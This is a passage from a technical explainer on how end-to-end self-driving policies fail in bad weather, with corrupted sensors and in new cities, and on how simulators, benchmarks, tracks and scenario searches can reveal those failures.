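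A raindrop on a lens and a crack in it can smear an image similarly, but safety engineers handle them under separate standards. Possenti and colleagues assign weather to ISO 21448 and a damaged lens to ISO 26262.

### How a poor image becomes a bad plan

The simplest consequence is late detection. Panwar and colleagues trained a camera-based vehicle detector on clear images and then tested it in fog. It found 62% of the labelled vehicles in clear air but only 25% at 50 m visibility. A second detector, trained on foggy images, found 59% at the same visibility. Most of the vehicles lost in fog were therefore still detectable in the images, but the first detector had not learned to recognise them. Software that removed the fog before detection recovered at most half of the lost accuracy.

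Poor light can also distort a model's estimates of distances and lane edges. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows a camera image in which an overexposed band hid vehicles and produced a false surface in the model's depth estimate. In a simulated night drive, the older TransFuser model classified a gravel shoulder as road and left the carriageway at a curve.

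A policy also outputs a path when its camera images are blank. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) fed blank images to its model, BridgeAD, in an open-loop test on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, and the collision rate of the plans rose from 0.09% to only 1.83%. In most recorded moments, a car can continue roughly as before without hitting anything. A low open-loop collision rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is using its cameras.

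### Roadworks and pedestrians in three kinds of weather

In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested two leading policies in CARLA on hazards that drivers meet regularly. Of the 100 routes, 75 have roadworks, 10 have pedestrians crossing or standing where a driver may not expect them, and 15 have people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. The policies were LEAD, a TFv6 model with three cameras, lidar and radar, and SimLingo, which has only a camera.

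| Measure | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score on Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score on Safe2Drive | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Success rate on Bench2Drive (%) | 82.10 | 67.27 |
| Success rate on Safe2Drive (%) | 37.00 | 48.00 |
| Safe2Drive routes with a collision (%) | 43 | 45 |

The fall in scores reflects both harder situations and worse weather, and the two effects can't be separated because there are no matching routes in easier conditions. Sahu and colleagues also report a stricter score of their own, which is 11.85 for LEAD and 15.27 for SimLingo. Most of the extra fall under this score comes from uncomfortable driving. The added safety penalties lowered LEAD's average only from 39.95 to 36.88, and the researchers then multiplied that by a comfort score of 0.321.

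Weather affected the two policies differently. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 6 of 34 routes on clear days, 4 of 33 in foggy dusk and 16 of 33 on stormy nights. LEAD's counts were 9, 10 and 7. Each route seems to have run in only one kind of weather, so the stormy routes might have been harder. That is less likely because LEAD hit fixed objects on fewer of the stormy routes than of the others. But stormy nights are both dark and wet, and the test cannot show which condition caused SimLingo's crashes.

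Red-light violations occurred mostly in good conditions. LEAD ran red lights on three routes, all on clear days, and SimLingo on six, four of them on clear days. Sahu and colleagues infer that the policies could detect the signals but did not reliably act on them. The counts are small, and the daytime routes may have had more traffic lights. LEAD also got stuck on 39% of the foggy routes, and a stuck car never reaches the next signal. Still, good visibility did not guarantee correct behaviour.

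In one stormy-night scene, a child ran across the road and was visible in SimLingo's camera for 0.65 seconds before the car hit the child at 35.9 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds and needs roughly the same distance to stop, even if it brakes immediately on a dry road. SimLingo's main error was therefore to approach too fast. LEAD had 1.2 seconds to react, but it alternately braked and accelerated, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h.

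### Tests with corrupted images

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested six end-to-end models on nuScenes recordings altered with image filters at the highest of five strengths. The table shows the percentage of plans that would have hit something, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. It omits SparseDrive, which the paper scored differently in the noise test.

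| Model | Clean | Noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| DistillDrive | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| ST-P3 | 1.61 | 5.13 | 5.38 | 6.58 | 2.42 |

Snow was the worst condition for every model in the table. CoIRL-AD's average path error barely changed in snow, from 0.63 to 0.64 metres, while its collision rate nearly tripled. Average path error, the usual open-loop measure, can therefore miss a large rise in collisions.

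Filter strengths are hard to relate to an ODD. "Fog at strength five" does not specify a visibility in metres, so a tester cannot compare it with a limit such as the imaginary robotaxi's 200 m. FogDrive's three fog densities correspond to visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, so they are more useful for setting a boundary.

The damage was more obvious in closed-loop tests, where one bad plan affects the next input. On ten Bench2Drive routes with strong noise, SparseDriveV2's success rate fell from 60% to 10% and SimLingo's from 70% to 40%. The share of routes with a collision rose from 20% to 80% for SparseDriveV2 and from 20% to 40% for SimLingo. Each route counts for ten percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

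Fang and colleagues tested a method that adjusts about 0.01% of a model's weights while it drives. The method compares the model's prediction of where the car would be with where it went. In the noise test, it removed an average of 30% of the added collisions. Because the weights change during driving, the policy on the road is no longer exactly the one the engineers approved.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) measured how much each driving model's errors grew when its sensor data were corrupted, and language-based models did comparatively well. Two that reason step by step, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, did worse than the other language-based models, possibly because an early misreading affects every later step. OpenEMMA's relative collision score looked good only because the model already collided often with clean images.

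### From one city to another

The standard nuScenes benchmark cannot show whether a policy depends on the city it was trained in. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the benchmark's training and test sets both contain scenes from Boston and Singapore. Cars drive on the left in Singapore, so a policy trained in Boston faces a concept shift there as well as unfamiliar buildings.

Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive on Boston alone and tested it in three districts of Singapore, with clean images.

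| Test area | Average path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10 |

These figures alone do not show how much of the fall is due to the move, because Singapore's streets might be harder for any policy. *RoCA* (2025) provides a better comparison by testing a model in the same city before and after training on local data, in scenes where the car turns. A small version of SparseDrive trained in Boston had an average path error of 1.061 metres and a collision rate of 0.281% in Singapore. Further training on Singapore data reduced these to 0.785 metres and 0.199%. For a model moved from Singapore to Boston, local training reduced the error from 1.014 to 0.671 metres and the collision rate from 0.241% to 0.122%. Local training thus reduced path errors and collision rates by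 between a quarter and a half, so at least that part was due to unfamiliarity.

A driving policy can be adapted to a new city without recordings of local drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) used a reward function to adapt a policy trained in Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. The adapted policies clearly outperformed the original in both cities.

A new street layout may be a smaller problem than a new country. *CORAL* (2026) trained a lidar-based policy in one CARLA town. Its success rate ranged from 68% to 99% across eight towns, and it stayed within 0.35 metres of the route on average in each. But the towns share a simulator and its traffic rules, so driving in them is a much weaker test than moving from Boston to Singapore.

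All the nuScenes tests are open-loop, and small samples can produce odd results. When Fang and colleagues tested the Boston policy on the few Singapore scenes with close interactions, its collision rate was 1.15% with clean images and 0.19% with the brightness filter. The filter is unlikely to have made the policy safer.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its cars now drive with cameras alone (Electrek, 2026). Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. Each company defends its choice on safety grounds.

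Elon Musk's main safety argument against extra sensors is that they create conflicts. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted by Futurism. According to Electrek (2025), he also said that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. As evidence, he claimed that Waymo couldn't use motorways, but Futurism notes that Waymo had been testing on them in Phoenix since 2024. Musk has also long called other sensors expensive and unnecessary, Fortune (2025) reports. Cheap sensors make it easier to equip a large customer fleet, which supplies training data.

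Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov responded to this position in a talk at a Y Combinator event, covered in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). He accepts that people drive with their eyes alone and that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product. But he argues that weak sensing gives a driverless car meant to be much safer than a human a safety curve that "flattens out way too early" (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*). He adds that different sensors complement each other, and that a car with several kinds can cope when a leaf covers a camera.

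The physics of the sensors supports Dolgov's view, since lidar and radar keep working in darkness and glare. Whether a policy benefits depends on how it combines the sensor data. Tao and colleagues tested this in CARLA with models that shared basic networks and training data.

| Driving score | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the corrupted sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
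| Both sensors, fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Their method, which estimates reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With fixed equal weights, adding a clean sensor to a corrupted one did not help, so Musk's concern has some basis for crude designs. TransFuser and the new method scored much higher with the same sensors, which shows that better engineering can at least partly resolve the conflict. The new method had an advantage because its training included the same kinds of simulated fault as the test. The table also does not compare a policy using only a clean camera with one using a clean camera and a faulty lidar, which would test Musk's claim most directly.

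More sensors helped in other controlled comparisons, though by varying amounts. *LEAD* (2025) found the combination of camera, lidar and radar best in CARLA. *SpaRC-AD* (Wolters, Gilg and colleagues, 2025) added radar to a design based on SparseDrive and reduced the average path error on nuScenes from 0.61 to 0.50 metres, but the collision rate was 0.09% with radar and 0.08% without. In FogDrive, radar improved vehicle detection at every fog density, but only by about one percentage point, and least in the densest fog. That radar covered only the area ahead, and its data did not include the strength of each reflection, so the test probably understates radar's value.

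Safe2Drive adds little to this dispute because LEAD and SimLingo differ in their networks and training as well as their sensors. Crediting lidar and radar for LEAD's better storm-night results would also mean blaming them for its worse results on the 25 pedestrian routes, where LEAD had collisions on 16 and SimLingo on 11. The comparison suggests that a policy with several sensors may hold up in a storm, but it can't establish that the sensors are the reason.

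Road data do not settle the matter either. Electrek puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, but that rate depends on the software and the operating area as well as the sensors. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune that the two companies' systems could not be compared statistically because the companies publish no comparable safety metrics. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in low visibility, and Waymo's cars, which have all three kinds of sensor, have driven into floodwater.

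On present evidence, extra sensors give a policy information that a camera cannot record in the dark or behind a dirty lens, but the policy may not use it. TransFuser++, for example, drove at a wall that its lidar could detect. A camera-only car can partly compensate by slowing down or staying parked in bad conditions, which shrinks its ODD.

### When conditions combine

Most tests change one condition at a time, even though combinations such as rain at night are common. Possenti and colleagues treat combined faults as a separate category and found that earlier work had rarely studied them. In one of the few such tests, Fang and colleagues gave UniAD blurred images and errors of about one metre in position and two degrees in heading. Its collision rate rose from 0.29% to 1.30%, more than with any single image filter. They did not report the three faults separately, so the result does not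 show whether the combination did more harm than the faults' separate effects added together.

Even simple addition can be enough to cause a crash. Suppose the imaginary robotaxi is travelling at its maximum of 50 km/h, or v = 13.9 m/s, when a pedestrian steps into its lane ahead and stands still. If the system takes τ seconds to confirm the detection and start braking, and the car then slows at a = 7 m/s², its stopping distance is

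vτ + v²/(2a).

The car first detects the pedestrian at 60 m in daylight, but at 28 m at night under street lighting. Raindrops on the lens make the detection flicker, so confirming it takes 1.2 seconds instead of 0.5. These values are all invented, and for simplicity, rain does not reduce the car's grip in this example.

| Conditions | First detection (m) | Delay (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
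|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clean lens | 60 | 0.5 | 20.7 | 39.3 |
| Night, clean lens | 28 | 0.5 | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Day, wet lens | 60 | 1.2 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
| Night, wet lens | 28 | 1.2 | 30.4 | −2.4 |

The car passes a night test and a rain test, but on a rainy night it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. The real result could be worse, because a wet road would lengthen the braking distance and raindrops would probably delay the first detection in the dark. At 40 km/h the car would stop in 22.2 m, with almost 6 m to spare. The robotaxi's ODD does not require that lower speed, because it limits rain, light and speed in separate rows.

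## Choosing a test bed

The choice of test bed partly determines whether a test reveals the collision on a rainy night. Suppose the engineer scores the policy on a recording of a human driver who had already slowed to 40 km/h. The policy then starts from a safe speed, so the engineer can't tell from the score that it would have arrived at 50. On the road, the policy has to cope with the results of its own earlier decisions, but a recording contains only situations that the human driver reached.

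### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the cost of imitation errors that grows with the square of the task's length. Let a drive have T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert reached. The bound follows in four steps.

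1. Until its first mistake, the policy has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is still in the kind of situation it trained on.
2. The chance of a first mistake is therefore at most ε per decision on average, and at most Tε over the whole drive.
3. After that mistake, the car may be in a situation the training data lack. In the worst case every remaining decision costs 1, which adds at most T.
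4. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

At ten decisions per second, a 20-second drive has T = 200 decisions. With ε = 0.001, the policy would make an average of 0.2 mistakes per drive if one mistake did not lead to others. The bound is 200² × 0.001 = 40, which is generous because it treats every first mistake as if it came at the start. If the error rate is constant and the policy never recovers, it makes a mistake in 18% of drives, and an average of 18.8 of its 200 decisions fall at or after the first mistake. That is 94 times the figure of 0.2. Doubling the drive to 40 seconds quadruples the bound to 160.

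Training on recovery can make the growth linear. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measured ε in the situations the policy itself reaches. With ε measured this way, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5, the bound for the same drive is 1 instead of 40. The bound would return to 40 only if the error rate in these less familiar situations were forty times higher, at 0.04. But some mistakes, such as hitting a pedestrian, cannot be undone, and then u can be as large as T.

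The training method DAgger lets the policy drive and records what the expert would have done in each situation the policy reaches. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The theorem counts each action as either right or wrong, but steering is continuous and a policy never reproduces a human's path exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. Expert data prevent this if they cover enough of the possible situations.

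*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured the effect on 90-degree turns at junctions. The plans of a model called garage left a 1 m corridor around a human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when garage started from the human's positions, and in 12% when it drove itself. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, although the harmful direction of rotation differed between models.

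The researchers also trained the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to make these turns. Its success rate in one simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on human drives, and to 76% after DAgger. Leaving out the examples from the policy's own drives lowered the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across three simulators. Training on artificial disturbances helped less. The policy then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control, but it turned no better without pushes.

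### The options

No single test bed combines real sensors, realistic traffic, full control and low cost.

| Test bed | What it can reveal | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Bad plans on real images, including rare recorded events | Very low | Drift, recovery, reactions of other road users |
| Four-second roll-outs (NAVSIM) | Plans that would soon hit something or leave the road | Low | Errors that take longer to develop |
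| Game engines (CARLA, Bench2Drive) | The effect of one controlled change over a whole drive | Hours per model | Artificial images, few kinds of scene |
| Simulators built from recordings | Drift and recovery in realistic images | Recordings and much computing | Views far from the recorded path, unrealistic traffic |
| Generative world models | Behaviour in scenes nobody recorded | Much computing | Roads and objects that change without cause |
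| Test tracks | Performance of real sensors, brakes and tyres | Site, staff and dummy targets | Few scenarios, staged surroundings |
| Supervised road driving | Problems nobody thought to stage | Vehicles, drivers and public risk | Rare events, outcomes the driver prevents |

### Recorded drives and Waymo's long-tail dataset

Average path error, the usual score on recorded drives, predicts closed-loop driving poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score in CARLA. A perfect predictor would reach −1, and with only seven models, −0.36 could easily be chance. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score.

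Path error misses the build-up of errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it also penalises valid alternatives. For example, a policy may pass a stopped bus on the left where the human driver waited behind it, and both choices can be right.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare driving situations, each 20 seconds long and filmed by eight cameras. The situations include animals on the road, people directing traffic and cyclists losing control. In a case study of the selection method, software searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs and kept 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving about 2,000 miles.

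For each situation in the validation set, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path per situation had to be acceptable. The rater feedback score then compares a policy's plan with these paths three and five seconds ahead. For a path with rating s, the plan earns

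s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m = max(Δ_along/τ_along, Δ_side/τ_side).

Δ is the plan's distance from the rated path, along the road or to the side, and τ is the tolerance. At 11 m/s or more, the sideways tolerance is 1.0 m after three seconds and 1.8 m after five. The tolerance along the road is four times larger, and both tolerances shrink at lower speeds. The score is the average of the best result among the three paths at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

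Suppose a plan runs 1.5 m to the side of a path rated 10, matches its position along the road and is far from the other two paths. At three seconds, m is 1.5, so the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. At five seconds, the plan is within tolerance and scores 10. The final score is the average of the two, 6.6.

Scores cannot fall below 4, so the worst plans can score the same as less serious errors. In one published example, a model turned right where all three rated paths turned left, and it scored 4. A plan to drive into a cyclist would also score at least 4. A safety tester therefore needs the number of plans that score 4 as well as the average score.

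Waymo's researchers checked the score against closed-loop outcomes by moving a simulated car along the rated paths while other road users reacted to it. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports that the rater feedback score picked the same best path as the simulator's measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for path error. Guessing would succeed in 33% if each case offered three paths. The rater score is thus much better than path error at choosing among given paths. But no policy was driving, so the car could not drift off the path, and the check cannot show how well the score predicts a whole drive.

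### Four seconds at a time

NAVSIM takes a recorded moment, asks the policy for one four-second plan and simulates the car following it through the recorded traffic. Wang and colleagues give the original score as

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12.

NC falls to zero if the car has a serious at-fault collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. Either error makes the whole score zero. The other terms measure the time margin before a collision, comfort and progress. The second version adds more traffic rules. It also adds a second plan, which starts four seconds later from a position near the human driver's.

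This score predicts closed-loop results far better than path error. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between it and the Bench2Drive driving score across eight models. Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83, while collision avoidance reached only 0.45. One reason is that nearly all the models avoided collisions in over 98% of NAVSIM scenes, so this measure barely separated them. Bench2Drive also rewards completing the route, so a metric can agree with it without being a good measure of safety.

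A benchmark can rank models roughly correctly even when all of them drive badly. Gao and colleagues tested four models that score close to a human on NAVSIM. The models' plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule, but the same models passed far fewer turns in three closed-loop simulators, even under a more lenient rule.

| Driver | NAVSIM score | Turns passed in AlpaSim (%) | Turns passed in Odyssey (%) | Turns passed in HUGSIM (%) |
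|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100.0 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

About half of the NAVSIM turns begin when the car is already turning, so a model only has to continue the turn. When the turn has not begun, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds and scores almost as well as one that turns. In the closed-loop simulators, at-fault collisions with other vehicles ended only about a tenth of the failed turns.

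### Why open-loop and closed-loop results differ

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap by running policies in recorded scenes that a game engine has redrawn. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by an average of NAVSIM-style scores along the way. The table shows results for eight-second runs, before and after the paper's changes to how the policies process images and choose plans.

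| Driver | Unmodified | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 91.1 | – |
| openpilot | 64.8 | – |
| RAP | 52.1 | 80.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 61.5 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to two causes, one of which is observational shift, meaning that the redrawn images differ from the photographs the policies were trained on. Adding a network that translates the policy's internal image features between the two styles recovered much of the performance lost to this shift.

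The researchers consider the other cause, objective mismatch, more important. Training rewards a plan for matching a whole recorded path, but in these runs the car followed each plan for only half a second before replanning. Training also ignores how other road users respond. Several of the policies propose many plans and choose one. Choosing by the simulator's true scores, rather than leaving the choice to the policy, improved the results, and the advantage grew once runs lasted longer than the four-second plan. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores also fell sharply as runs grew longer.

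DiffusionDriveV2 added reinforcement learning with an open-loop reward, which raised its NAVSIM score above DiffusionDrive's, but it drove worse than DiffusionDrive in BridgeSim.

The modified policies combined this translation network with a new rule for ranking plans, and they kept an existing plan unless a new one ranked higher. These changes raised DiffusionDriveV2's score among reactive vehicles from 31.9 to 54.0. The paper's headline gain of "up to 22%" matches this rise of 22 points, which is a relative gain of 69%. The gains probably overstate the improvement in driving, because the new ranking rule uses nearly the same criteria as the final score and assumes an accurate map. The unmodified policies' scores are also poor estimates of road performance, because they combine the effects of unfamiliar images and bad planning.

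### Game engines

CARLA gives a tester the most control. It can repeat a route with one object changed, which is how Fail2Drive isolated the effect of unfamiliar obstacles. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes with 44 kinds of interactive scenario. Its driving score, like Fail2Drive's, multiplies route completion by penalty factors, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A policy that completes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42 out of 100.

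Wang and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points, so a smaller difference between two policies is weak evidence that one is better. The software around the policy can have a larger effect. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores the model's steering and aims at the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of frames.

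On a ten-route subset, removing this override cut UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate from 30% to zero. Another well-known model, VAD, still scored about 52. A program that ignored all sensors and drove towards the route points at 5 m/s scored 48.6. Ten routes are too few for fine comparisons, but the blind program came within five points of both models' original scores, which shows that the score measured little of their driving ability. Testers should run such a baseline before they trust any closed-loop score.

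### Simulators that imitate real scenes

Simulators such as HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey build a three-dimensional scene from recordings of real drives. The policy can leave the recorded path, and the simulator draws what its cameras would see from there. The policy therefore sees realistic images, and its errors can build up as it drives.

Results still depend heavily on the simulator. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in HUGSIM but 9% in AlpaSim. In Gao and colleagues' tests, five models passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results, and 36% in the other two. An overall score can also hide a specific weakness. WA-JEPA and garage both scored 0.46 in HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA's pass rate on turns was 17 percentage points higher. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success for each manoeuvre.

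Generative world models produce each new image with a trained network, so they can show places and events that no car recorded. Zhao and colleagues found that in one such simulator, DriveArena, lane markings differed between the front and rear cameras, and junctions changed shape from one moment to the next. A policy that swerves in such a scene may be responding sensibly to the simulator's error. The generator also learned from recordings, so its images are likely to be least reliable in the rare situations that testers most want to simulate.

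### Tracks and public roads

A test track is the only place to measure how a real car brakes for a dummy pedestrian in real rain. The measurements include the effects of delays, dirty lenses and tyre grip, which simulators approximate. Each run takes staff and preparation, so engineers can test dozens or hundreds of cases on a track, compared with many thousands in a simulator. A track is also simpler than a street, and a policy may react differently to a dummy than to a person.

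Supervised road driving exposes a policy to the real mixture of traffic, weather and streets, but informative events are scarce. At the rate in Waymo's case study, a fleet drives about 3,000 miles for each mile of the rare situations studied there. Safety drivers also take over before many errors become crashes, so engineers have to use simulation to judge whether the policy would have recovered.

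### Checking that a simulated failure is real

A tester can begin by replaying the human's recorded drive under the same rules as the policy, because a policy's failure needs closer inspection where the human drive also fails. In Odyssey, 11% of the human turns failed because a corner of the car left the scorer's drivable area. That area ends 1 to 6 metres inside the kerb, and the human never left it by more than 0.8 metres. In HUGSIM's full scenarios, the human drive scored 0.88 without added vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a recording cannot avoid a car the simulator has inserted.

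A tester can check whether rendering artefacts affect a policy by giving it a real photograph and the simulator's image from the same position, then comparing the plans. Gao and colleagues did this for the garage policy at 182 moments during turns. It planned wrongly at four moments with one kind of image and five with the other, so poor rendering did not explain its failures. This check works only on the recorded path, because there are no photographs taken from the positions the policy strayed to. Zhao and colleagues found that HUGSIM produced blurred ghosts around moving vehicles, and that policies often mistook these ghosts for obstacles.

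Unrealistic traffic can also create failures. AlpaSim's vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so they often hit the test car from behind when its policy drives more cautiously than the human driver did. Rerunning the scene with vehicles that brake and keep their distance shows whether the collision depends on the replayed movements. The tester should also ask whether a human driver could and would have acted as the other vehicle did in the simulation.

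The controller and the exact starting point need the same scrutiny. Gao and colleagues gave one policy a different controller in Odyssey, and it passed only 6 of 12 turns it had previously completed. In HUGSIM, they ran each turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, speed or heading. Most models had mixed results on 23–41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. A single failure therefore shows that the policy can fail there, but not that it usually does.

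If a serious failure remains after these checks, engineers can reproduce it on a track with the same road layout, speeds and timing, using soft targets for other road users. They should compare the planned paths as well as the outcomes, because a car can avoid a collision by luck. One safe run does not refute the simulation, because a few degrees of heading may change the result. Testers should also inspect some simulated successes, because faulty test software can hide failures too, as UniAD's default score shows.

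### Matching the question to the test bed

1. **Has a software update made known situations worse?** Run both versions on recorded drives, including rare events, and inspect the lowest scores.
2. **Which of many versions deserves a longer test?** Use NAVSIM-style roll-outs to select candidates, but not to approve one.
3. **Does the policy depend on a particular cue or condition?** Use a game engine and change one thing at a time.
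4. **Can the policy complete a manoeuvre and correct its own errors?** Use at least two simulators built from recordings, preferably ones its developers did not use, and vary the starting point.
5. **Does the result depend on real sensors, braking or grip?** Reproduce the most serious cases on a track.
6. **What has nobody thought to test?** Drive on public roads with a trained supervisor, after the policy has passed the earlier tests.

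*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in which other road users react. When the two disagree, the tester should find the scenes responsible and check whether the fault lies in the policy, the images, the traffic or the controller, because averaging the scores would hide the problem.

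## Generating scenarios that make the policy fail

A tester who has chosen a test bed still needs situations to run in it. Random traffic produces few dangerous ones, so engineers write scenarios with adjustable details and search for the settings at which the policy fails. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the ODD attributes to test, such as the road type, the light and the kinds of road user.
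2. Describe a sequence of events, and give each adjustable detail (a parameter) a range.
3. Define failure as something the simulator can measure, such as a collision or a gap below half a metre.
4. Search the ranges for failures.
5. Discard cases that are physically impossible or that no driver could have avoided.
6. Group the remaining failures by cause.

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes three levels of detail that engineers use to specify scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter.

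### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose the imaginary robotaxi is about to pass a parked van when a pedestrian walks out from behind it, straight across the lane. Oncoming traffic rules out a swerve. The logical scenario's two parameters are d, the distance from the car's front to the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian first becomes visible, and w, the pedestrian's speed. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) puts the average walking speed at 1.5 m/s, so a range of 1 to 3 m/s covers slow walkers and people who run.

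The pedestrian walks without slowing down, entering the car's path after 1 m and leaving it after 3 m. The car is 5 m long and travels at speed v. Its driver needs τ = 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at a = 6 m/s². These values are invented.

The driver can avoid a collision in two ways. One is to drive on and clear the line before the pedestrian reaches the car's path, which works if d < v/w − 5. The other is to brake fully and still be short of the line when the pedestrian leaves the path, at t = 3/w. By then the car has covered

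x = vt − a(t − τ)²/2,

or vτ + v²/(2a) if it has already stopped, so braking works if d > x. Between these two limits, no driver at that speed can avoid the collision.

| Pedestrian's speed (m/s) | Unavoidable distances at 40 km/h (m) | Unavoidable distances at 30 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.1–15.8 | 3.3–10.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.4–15.5 | 0.6–10.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.6–13.7 | 0–9.5 |
| 3.0 | 0–10.4 | 0–7.6 |

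Combining the four walking speeds with distances of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 m gives 20 concrete cases. A crash is unavoidable in ten of them at 40 km/h and in seven at 30 km/h. The tester shouldn't use the policy's own speed to decide which crashes are unavoidable, because that would excuse crashes caused by approaching too fast. If 30 km/h is a careful speed beside parked vans, the tester discards seven cases and keeps 13. A policy that arrives at 40 km/h will crash in four of those 13 whatever it does once the pedestrian appears, because it approached too fast.

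The assumed reaction time matters just as much. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 second makes three more cases unavoidable at 30 km/h. The tester should therefore set both values before seeing any results.

### Covering the ranges

The simplest search runs every combination of scenario parameter values on a grid. Its objective is coverage, so it tests easy cases as thoroughly as dangerous ones. Each new parameter multiplies the number of runs.

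Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values for any two or three parameters, rather than for all of them at once. The ten ODD attributes from the first section, with three values each, have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values. Each test contains 45 pairs, so covering them all takes at least nine tests, and real test sets need only a few more. Such a set would include rain at night, but it could miss a failure that also requires a wet lens unless the tester covers triples.

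*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds tests at both ends of every range. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a further step, in which engineers randomly sample exact values from the chosen intervals, often based on how common those values are on real roads. They then cluster the results to pick representative cases.

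Measuring which conditions were tested gives little information about what happened in the tests. For simulators built on world models, *WM-Cov* (2026) also records which kinds of interaction, behaviour and failure occurred, singly and in pairs, and whether each run was valid as evidence. It defines coverage as the share of these categories that the tests reached.

Testers of conventional machinery often run only the worst cases and assume that easier ones will pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight driving systems, four of them end-to-end models, and found that the assumption fails for all eight. A policy may stop for a pedestrian at 12 m and hit one at 16 m, so testers also have to sample the middle of each range.

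### Bayesian and evolutionary search

Bayesian optimisation searches for the list of parameter values x that maximises a danger score f(x), using the results so far to choose the next case.

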